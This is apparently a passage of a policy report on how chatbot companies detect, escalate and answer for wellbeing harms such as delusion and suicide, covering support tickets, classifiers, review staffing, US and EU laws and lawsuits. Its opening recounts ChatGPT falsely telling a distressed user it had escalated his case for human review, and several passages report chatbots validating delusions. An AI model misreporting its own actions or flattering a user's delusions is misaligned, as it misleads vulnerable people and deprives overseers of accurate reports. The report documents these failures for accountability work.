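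Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now" (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). When Brooks doubted this, ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

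None of this was true. ChatGPT had no way to send a conversation to a reviewer, and it could not detect whether any automatic flag existed. Its claims were so insistent that Adler wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

It is worse for a chatbot to claim falsely that it has reported a problem than to make no such claim, because a user who thinks he has warned the company has no reason to try again. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends that companies give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly test whether it describes them honestly. Companies could also build the reporting feature that ChatGPT described.

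Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff. He reported a severe psychological impact, offered the transcripts, and warned that other users might not be as lucky. After some automated messages, he got a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked support to escalate his report immediately to the trust and safety or legal team. The next reply explained that chatbots make things up and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. Brooks wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

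The advice about the thumbs-down was especially unhelpful. OpenAI had recently traced the flattery in HH to users' ratings, and a deluded user is likely to approve of replies that support the delusion. Brooks was ready to give those replies a thumbs-down only after he had recovered.

Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who face an enormous number of questions and often aren't equipped to help someone in crisis. Someone may also have forwarded Brooks's emails without telling him. But whoever answered the first one seems to have treated a report of psychological harm as a question about settings. When Nolan asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson said the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That was relevant to the chatbot, but it didn't explain how support staff would handle similar emails.

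OpenAI also takes complaints through a web form and buttons for flagging content that might be illegal or break its terms, according to its 2024 transparency report for the European Union. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting process by submitting 20 reports of harmful content from ChatGPT. It got one response, which did not address the content or offer a next step, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, and OpenAI may have read the other 19 reports without answering. But people who never get an answer will probably stop sending reports.

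### What the classifiers could have caught

A company can look for trouble during a conversation, without waiting for complaints, by using classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into categories. When Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He told Nolan that they could detect ChatGPT "over-validating this person", but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

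Adler's test shows that OpenAI had a tool that could have caught the problem. But it is unclear whether the company was applying safety classifiers to ChatGPT's conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, so we can't conclude that it ignored alerts from them. The test also doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly flag a novelist or an excited student, because Adler ran it on a case he already knew was bad.

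The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted the teenager's chats selectively, according to an Observer investigation in Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026).

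The allegation could be true even if OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm that spring, as reported, because software can label a message without any employee looking at the label. If the family is right, the detector worked but nobody had the job of acting on its results.

OpenAI had an automated system that tracked each account's rule violations and sent the user warnings, according to the company's 2024 report. Such warnings may deter a fraudster, but they are ill-suited to someone who is suicidal.

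### Too many conversations for human reviewers

No company is likely to hire enough people to read every worrying conversation. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each user would take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 2,500 people. That doesn't include time spent on false alarms or on users with other problems.

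According to the Pulitzer Center, Sarah, a former member of OpenAI's small and overstretched review team, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes its reviewers as trained staff who work in secure systems with limited access to users' information, but doesn't mention how many there are or how quickly they work.

A review team that is only slightly too small soon falls far behind. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 900. After a month, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days if the reviewers take cases in order. They can take the most urgent first, but then they may never get to the others, which would probably include many cases of slowly growing delusions.

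AI models can do some of the reading for human reviewers. OpenAI uses them to search past conversations for its chatbot's mistakes and generate reports that describe what went wrong, quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user. These reports help more in correcting a chatbot than a reviewer's decision to ban an account does.

### Alerts for users, parents and friends

Most features that OpenAI and Anthropic have described since 2025 either change the chatbot's next reply or alert someone outside the company. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) mentions a router that sends sensitive conversations, in real time, to models that handle them more safely. This is probably the fastest remedy, because no employee has to act first.

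OpenAI has also added safety summaries, notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation into another. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that its changes improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about a user could affect later conversations.

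OpenAI may alert parents who link their account to a teenager's if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It sends only the information parents need to support the teenager. In February and again in April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact who would get similar alerts.

Reports from October 2026 suggest that ChatGPT's protections for teenagers are unreliable. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The Los Angeles Times covered a report that suicide safeguards had not alerted parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Parents may be worse off relying on an alert that never arrives than knowing they have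 to watch for themselves.

Anthropic's app shows a banner with helplines when a detection system separate from Claude finds signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or emotional distress. The banner may also offer a tool for making a personal safety plan. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, once the banner has been shown, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic protects users' privacy by not sharing conversations with the helplines, and using them has no consequences for a user's account. But Anthropic doesn't describe a way for a helpline counselor to tell the company if a caller mentions that Claude said something harmful.

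Few of these features would have helped Brooks, since most of them look for acute distress and he was talking mainly about mathematics.

Anthropic has also published a protocol for suicide and self-harm that covers warnings from outside its detection system, such as reports from users or third parties. Staff follow internal procedures to judge how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, then choose a response. A brother worried about his sister would have a recognized way to report his concern. But the protocol doesn't specify who makes the decision or how soon, and a letter about delusion that didn't mention suicide might get low priority.

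### Researchers, reporters and support groups

Outsiders can find a pattern by collecting cases that a company hears about separately or not at all. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. A support group called The Human Line has collected 376 self-reports of psychiatric emergencies involving various chatbots, according to the Observer investigation.

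Families can't report a chatbot if they don't know it is involved. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, was admitted to a psychiatric facility in April 2025 after long conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. His relatives had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected Grok but could not make himself understood. Months later he found a news article about The Human Line and learned that others had had similar experiences.

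Even researchers with precise findings may have trouble getting them to the right person. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student, simulated a conversation with a vulnerable user that became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely and improved as the conversation went on. When the Observer asked Google about the findings, a spokesperson said the company hadn't seen the conversations or the prompt and couldn't fully assess them, and xAI didn't reply.

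Google needed that evidence, but a press office is a poor place to ask for it. Software companies commonly publish an address where researchers can report security flaws privately. A similar address for wellbeing concerns would let someone like Nicholls send transcripts to staff who could repeat the test.

An anonymous member of the council that advises OpenAI on wellbeing told the Observer that the council talks to people at the company who "recognise these issues as issues" but has no direct contact with the rest. Council members did not know how OpenAI had arrived at its estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

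### Who decides to call the police

OpenAI's most detailed public account of escalation concerns users who may hurt other people. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, act against the account or ask for an in-depth investigation. Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

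The criteria are flexible enough that OpenAI may report a user who has not mentioned a target, a means or a time, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies them. An investigator who has read the conversation may want to call the police at once. A lawyer may worry about disclosing private messages, and an executive may see merit in both positions. OpenAI doesn't say in its account which of them makes the final decision or how long they have to make it. A company that copies this process for wellbeing harms should specify both.

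OpenAI treats users who may harm themselves differently from those who may harm others. In September 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's April 2026 account still describes police referrals only for harm to others.

### The case against more monitoring

OpenAI has good reasons for its caution about self-harm. People may not tell anyone they are suicidal if they fear it will lead to a police visit. Alerting a parent could put a teenager in danger if the parent is the cause of the distress. Police visits can also end badly. Nolan recounts that in April 2025 a father called the police hoping to get a psychiatric evaluation for his son, who had developed delusions while using ChatGPT, and the encounter ended in the son's death.

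Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have the same privacy as conversations with a therapist, according to Dazed. The comparison also supports some intervention, because therapists have to break confidentiality in certain emergencies. Axios describes a 29-year-old woman whose suicidal intent a therapist would have had to report, but ChatGPT did not. But a chatbot company doesn't know its users the way a therapist knows a patient, and it has to pick out a few dangerous cases among hundreds of millions of people.

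Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, and a company with a billion users has a detector that finds all 1,000 of them. If the detector also flags one in 1,000 harmless users, reviewers will have to read the private conversations of about a million harmless people. Even if they clear 99% of those people, the police will get the names of about 10,000 harmless users along with the 1,000 dangerous ones.

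Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. A company that allows this can't easily claim that privacy prevents it from reading a conversation to protect someone. But Cox had seen real prompts himself, which shows that giving more people access creates more opportunities for leaks.

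A company can avoid much of this conflict by monitoring its chatbot's replies instead of diagnosing its users. Adler's test did this when it flagged ChatGPT's messages for excessive validation. If software finds that a chatbot keeps endorsing someone's grandiose claims, it can switch the conversation to a more careful model without an employee reading it or anyone outside the company knowing. Such monitoring can make mistakes, but an unnecessary change of model does much less damage than an unnecessary police visit. An employee would need to read the messages only when someone might be in immediate danger.

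### One support ticket from arrival to retraining

The hypothetical company from the start of this report sent a worried brother a helpline number and closed his ticket. A better process would give each ticket a severity level, a deadline and a person who has to make a decision.

| Level | What the message describes | Decision due within | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 30 minutes, day or night | Duty lead |
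| 2 | Signs of delusion, mania or suicidal thinking without immediate danger | 4 hours, day or night | Duty lead |
| 3 | Growing dependence, or a harmful reply with nobody known to be at risk | 3 working days | Wellbeing analyst |
| 4 | A complaint about tone, memory or settings | Usual support times | Support agent |

The duty lead works for the wellbeing owner, and the ticket shows the name of whoever is on duty. Any employee can raise a ticket's level, but only the duty lead can lower it, with a written reason. The time limit starts when the message arrives. If it runs out, the system calls the wellbeing owner.

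Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so the company needs at least five people who can act as duty lead. That should be enough for a fairly large support operation. If 20,000 tickets arrive each week and 1% are at the top two levels, the duty leads will have 200 cases, which will take 100 hours at half an hour each. Reading tickets takes much less work than reading conversations, because a user or relative has already noticed that something is wrong.

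The brother's letter arrives at 9:00 on a Tuesday. He writes that his sister has been talking to the chatbot for three weeks about a scientific discovery, hardly sleeps, and has stopped seeing her friends. Software finds no mention of suicide and suggests level 3. At 9:40 a support agent checks the letter against a one-page list of warning signs, which doesn't require diagnosing anyone, and raises it to the more urgent level 2.

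The duty lead has until 13:00 to decide what to do. She writes to the brother with advice on talking to his sister, the number of a helpline that also supports relatives, and guidance on when to call emergency services. She can't tell him what his sister has written, or even whether his sister has an account, because he could be an abusive former partner using a false name.

He has included his sister's email address, so the duty lead can run a classifier on the chatbot's recent replies to that account. It finds that 61 of the last 100 replies endorsed a grandiose claim, so the duty lead switches the account to a more cautious model and turns on break reminders. The sister gets a notice explaining the change and can ask for a review. The duty lead hasn't read any of the sister's messages, and would not have changed the account if the classifier had found nothing.

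On Wednesday the duty lead sends the wellbeing owner a one-page record of the chatbot's behavior, without the sister's name. The owner has five working days to decide whether the fault affects other accounts. Data scientists run the same classifier on a random sample of long conversations and compare the results with those from before the latest update.

If the rate of endorsement has not changed and is within the owner's limit, the owner may decide against retraining and record the reasons. If the rate has doubled, researchers write 200 simulated conversations that follow the same pattern but contain none of the sister's words. The owner sets a deadline for the training staff to correct the model and adds the new conversations to the release tests. The next version can't launch until it passes them, unless the safety office or the chief executive makes an exception under the release procedure.

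The ticket stays open until the owner records a decision. The duty lead then tells the brother what the company decided about its product, without disclosing anything about his sister. Support managers should not count the delay against their agents, or agents will learn to put such letters at level 4.

Twice a year, the company's internal auditors could send in 20 invented letters, as CCDH did with its reports, and count how many reached the duty lead in time.

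## Answering to regulators and courts

A company can ignore its own auditors more easily than a regulator or a judge. American lawmakers have written two kinds of laws for chatbot companies, frontier-safety laws that deal with catastrophes and companion-chatbot laws that deal mostly with suicide. Neither kind requires a company to make anyone responsible for a harm like Allan Brooks's delusion. A European code comes closer, because it requires a company to report even a single death.

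### Fifty people in a single incident

The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

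A risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets three conditions:

1. It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
2. The harm would arise from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

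Deaths that follow separate conversations seem to fail the second condition. A lawyer could argue that one faulty update, such as the GPT-4o version that flattered users, is a single incident however many conversations it affects, since the law doesn't define "incident". But the third condition would still exclude these deaths. Talking someone into suicide is not on its list of crimes, and a person who does so usually faces some other charge. In 2019, for example, Massachusetts's highest court upheld an involuntary manslaughter conviction in such a case.

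Another possible route is the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law sets no minimum number of victims for this and doesn't define loss of control. A family's lawyer might argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's instructions. The developer would answer that the phrase refers to a model that escapes human direction, which is probably the better reading given the rest of the law.

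SB 53 also lets companies decide who is responsible. They must describe their "internal governance practices" but don't have to name an executive. They must also give the public a way to contact them, but the law sets no standard for replies, so the support emails that Brooks received might have met this requirement.

The law's whistleblower protections have a similar limit. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger anonymously within the company and get monthly updates on its response, and officers and directors will see the reports every quarter. A researcher who finds that a chatbot worsens mania gets none of this and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

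The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical in scope to California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after they have reason to believe it happened. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

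The RAISE Act does require each large developer to give the state the names of a first, second and third point of contact and to update the filing when the information changes. But these people are responsible only for receiving officials' inquiries, so a company could list three lawyers. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That is fair to a defendant, but it gives the company no reason to decide beforehand who is responsible.

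Legislators had a reasonable case for such a narrow scope. A law about engineered viruses needs different tests and officials from a law about lonely users. Under both states' laws, the new duties also do not replace a company's duties under other laws.

### One death under the European code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfill them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have signed, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

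A signatory must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, about a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and about serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. The company must report even if the model's involvement was indirect, or if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model contributed. According to DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act similarly defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health. A psychotic episode that put a user in hospital would seem to qualify.

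The first report covers the victim, the model and the chain of events. It can have gaps as long as the company records what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyze the root cause, including which of the model's replies led to the harm, and describe any related pattern the company has found.

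These deadlines start only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It is unclear whether a company counts as aware when one support agent has read about the involvement in an email. The code partly addresses this by telling signatories to check police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and to inform users of any direct channel for reporting incidents. Its preamble describes a problem familiar from the GM investigation, that information about an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns what happened.

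The code is also more specific than the American laws about who does the work. Signatories must assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance roles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also give the people in these roles suitable staff, money, computing power and access to information. These resources cover much of what an owner needs, and the requirements give the board's auditors a standard to check the company against.

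But those roles apply to systemic risks, and the four that every signatory must consider are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't fit a chatbot that agrees with one sleepless man. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists "public mental health" as an example of where to look. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Transluce found that older models reinforced delusions more often than newer ones, which suggests that this harm isn't specific to those capabilities.

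A signatory could therefore have to report a user's death within 10 days but not have to appoint anyone to prevent similar deaths. Someone must still investigate the death and write the analysis of its cause, and the sensible choice is the wellbeing owner, who can change the model afterwards. A company that leaves the report to its lawyers will meet the deadline but may learn little from what happened.

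### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

New York's companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's followed in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Both apply to harm to one person at a time, so they avoid the main problem with the frontier laws, but they cover only some chatbots and some harms.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude probably fall within the definition, because people don't use them only for work.

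*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, but Character.AI would struggle to argue this for its characters. The staff who decide whether a chatbot asks users how they feel may therefore also decide whether the law applies to it.

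Both laws require companies to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm to a crisis service. California also requires companies to publish details of the protocol. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. New York requires companies to remind users of any age that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

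Neither protocol has to cover delusion, mania or dependence. If New York's law had applied to Brooks's conversations, he would have received about five notices during each 14-hour day with ChatGPT. Each would have been a reminder that he was not talking to a person, but he was mistaken about something else.

From July 1, 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The law allows nothing else in the report, so it will not include figures on deaths or on replies that made a user worse. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a company whose chatbot misses half of the users in crisis will report about half as many referrals as one whose chatbot finds them all, and its product might look safer. New York's law requires no regular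 reports.

The laws differ more in their penalties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 100,000 people each proved that a violation injured them, the company would owe at least $100 million. Those injuries would be difficult to prove, but the possibility gives a company a stronger reason to check that its protocol works.

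Neither law requires a company to name the person responsible for the protocol. California's legislature has since considered another companion-chatbot bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, so a company should check for amendments before relying on the current definitions.

### Sixty deaths under five sets of rules

Suppose a company releases an update that makes its chatbot worse at responding to despair. Over the next six months, 60 users in California, 60 in New York and 60 in the EU die by suicide after separate conversations with it. The company has signed the European code, and the companion laws cover its chatbot. The company reasonably suspects that the update contributed to each death.

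| Rule | What the company must report | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Probably nothing | Separate events, and no conduct on the law's list |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably nothing | Same definition as California's |
| EU code of practice | Each death in the EU, within 10 days of learning that the model was involved | One death is enough |
| California's SB 243 | The year's total of crisis referrals | The report excludes deaths |
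| New York's companion law | Nothing | The law has no reporting duty |

The company could learn of 120 deaths in the two states without having to report any of them to either state. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same threshold. If staff build their incident system around such definitions, it may have no category for a single death.

The European rule could instead produce too many reports. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. A company that reported every such death would overwhelm the AI Office with cases that reveal little about its model. The code allows a company to combine similar incidents in one report, which would leave the office fewer to read and make patterns easier to see.

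### What regulators have asked the companies

Regulators can ask about internal responsibility even where no law requires companies to name who is responsible. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they develop and approve characters for companion chatbots, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. To answer the question about approval properly, a company has to say who approves what. The FTC issued the orders under a power meant for studying an industry, so it was not accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

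In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had gone further and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such documents can show who received a warning and what they did next, which a company's account of its process may leave out.

The most direct request came from state attorneys general (2025), who wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies on December 9, 2025, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In total, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). They set out 16 changes and gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to them.

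The attorneys general asked each company to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to make "named executives and designated individuals" responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs. They also asked each company to make safety count in the performance reviews of staff and leaders. If OpenAI accepted these requests, it could not let the executive responsible for ChatGPT's growth decide whether an update is safe.

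The wording would let a company name one executive for safety problems, another for the model's outputs and a third for product releases, leaving gaps between their responsibilities. The attorneys general also defined a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, so whoever was responsible for such outputs would be responsible for wrong dates and bad arithmetic as well as for a user's psychosis. Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out. But the signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing state laws on defective products and unfair business practices.

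Six months later, several states sent OpenAI legally binding subpoenas in an investigation of users' safety, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. OpenAI promised to respond constructively and pointed to its protections for minors and people in difficulty. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no replies, so it isn't publicly known whether the states asked who was responsible for what.

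Earlier that month, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek help and that it had cooperated with the police. The case is mainly about harm to other people, but it shows that outsiders who can't tell which executive was responsible may simply sue the chief executive.

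### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already had unusual influence over OpenAI. Because the company began as a nonprofit, it needed them not to object when it reorganized its business in October 2025. In return, it accepted conditions on safety.

Under the most important condition, the Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's directors must also put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI separately promised California that it would keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

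The committee's power to halt a release appears broad enough to cover harms to wellbeing. It could now stop an update like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even though the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for flattery. The promise about teenagers also suggests that the attorneys general were concerned about more than catastrophes.

The committee is still a poor substitute for an owner. Its members are part-time directors who learn about a model from what the staff show them, and OpenAI makes many small changes to ChatGPT that would never reach a board. The committee's power would be more useful if someone at the company had to send it every failed wellbeing test. A regulator could check whether the agreements protect users by asking for the wellbeing results the committee saw before the last three releases.

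### Whose knowledge counts in court

Courts rarely need to solve the problem of many hands before they award damages. An employer is generally liable for harm its employees cause through carelessness at work, so a family can win without proving which engineer or manager was at fault. Even after paying damages, the company may never find out who should have acted.

Claims that depend on what the company knew are more complicated. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The bank argued that no single employee had known enough to commit the crime. The court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the total of what its employees knew, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among them. Other courts have been wary of this idea, especially in cases that require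 intent to deceive. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government add together what different employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in lawsuits over chatbots. In a negligence claim, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have known and done. If one department has the relevant study and another has the family's letter, a jury may well conclude that a careful company would have connected the two. In a design defect claim, the company's knowledge may hardly matter.

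Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death, in a state court in San Francisco. They also sued Altman and ten unnamed employees, whom they accused of helping to rush GPT-4o through its safety tests in 2024. Plaintiffs in California routinely include unnamed defendants, but the family did so because they believed that particular people had made the decision and couldn't identify them from outside the company.

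The allegation about 377 flagged messages raises the newer question of whether OpenAI knew about the messages if software labeled them but no employee read the labels. The court in the Bank of New England case added up what people knew, so its reasoning may not extend to a classifier. The family may not need an answer for its negligence claim, since it can argue that a careful company would have had someone read the most serious alerts.

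OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. By the end of 2025 no court had decided which account was right. More claims have followed, including one from a Canadian mother that Condon reported in June 2026.

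Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the design of Character.AI's chatbot had made him dependent on it. The companies asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

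The judge also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had assisted Character.AI, whose founders had developed similar technology while working at Google. Garcia's allegations, if true, made it plausible that Google had known the product was dangerous. A warning from one company's staff can therefore become evidence about another company's product. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what anyone at Google knew.

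No jury will decide that in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. According to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, and Disney has offered $20 million to license its technology and is hiring many of its staff. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, so people with newer claims may recover little. The technology could outlast the company that families held responsible for it, and any company that licenses it will need to put someone of its own in charge of preventing harm to users.

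Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors and publish safety test results. The duty would apply before anyone was hurt, which is an advantage over a lawsuit, but because it would cover only minors, it would not have protected Brooks, who was 47.

### Whether lawsuits discourage written warnings

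Lawsuits have influenced products. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued it, and Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Press coverage and the FTC's orders came at about the same time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. There is much less evidence that lawsuits lead companies to say who is responsible for users' wellbeing.

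It may even do the opposite. Valukas found that some GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. In a 2008 presentation, GM advised staff to avoid the word "defect" and write that a part "does not perform to design". Later, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had interfered with research on harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

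California's rules on punitive damages add to the temptation. A jury can generally impose punitive damages on a corporation only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent" took part in the misconduct or approved it. A managing agent is someone with real discretion over company policy. This description fits a wellbeing owner who can order a model retrained, but not a support agent. A cynical lawyer might therefore advise a company to leave knowledge of harms with junior staff and give nobody the authority to act on it.

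This would be bad advice even for a company that cared only about money. Users write to whomever they like, and in March 2025 some wrote to Altman, an officer. Employees also discuss problems on Slack whether or not anyone keeps a formal record. If the case reaches court, the family's lawyers will find the messages that raised the alarm but no document explaining what the company decided or why. The company can defend itself much more easily with a record showing that the owner considered the warning, ran a trial and had reasons for the decision.

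Records are least likely to be honest when employees can't tell which sentences a jury might read. A company can reduce this risk by asking staff to record what they observed and what they recommend, and leaving questions of legal fault to lawyers. Lawyers should be able to comment on a warning but not delete it or decide whether it reaches the owner. Once a company expects to be sued, it must preserve the relevant records anyway.

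Lawmakers could help by giving incident reports legal protection. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies must keep their documentation for at least five years. California and New York exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests. A companion-chatbot law could include these protections and require companies to report deaths and severe psychiatric harm and to tell the regulator which executive signs the reports.
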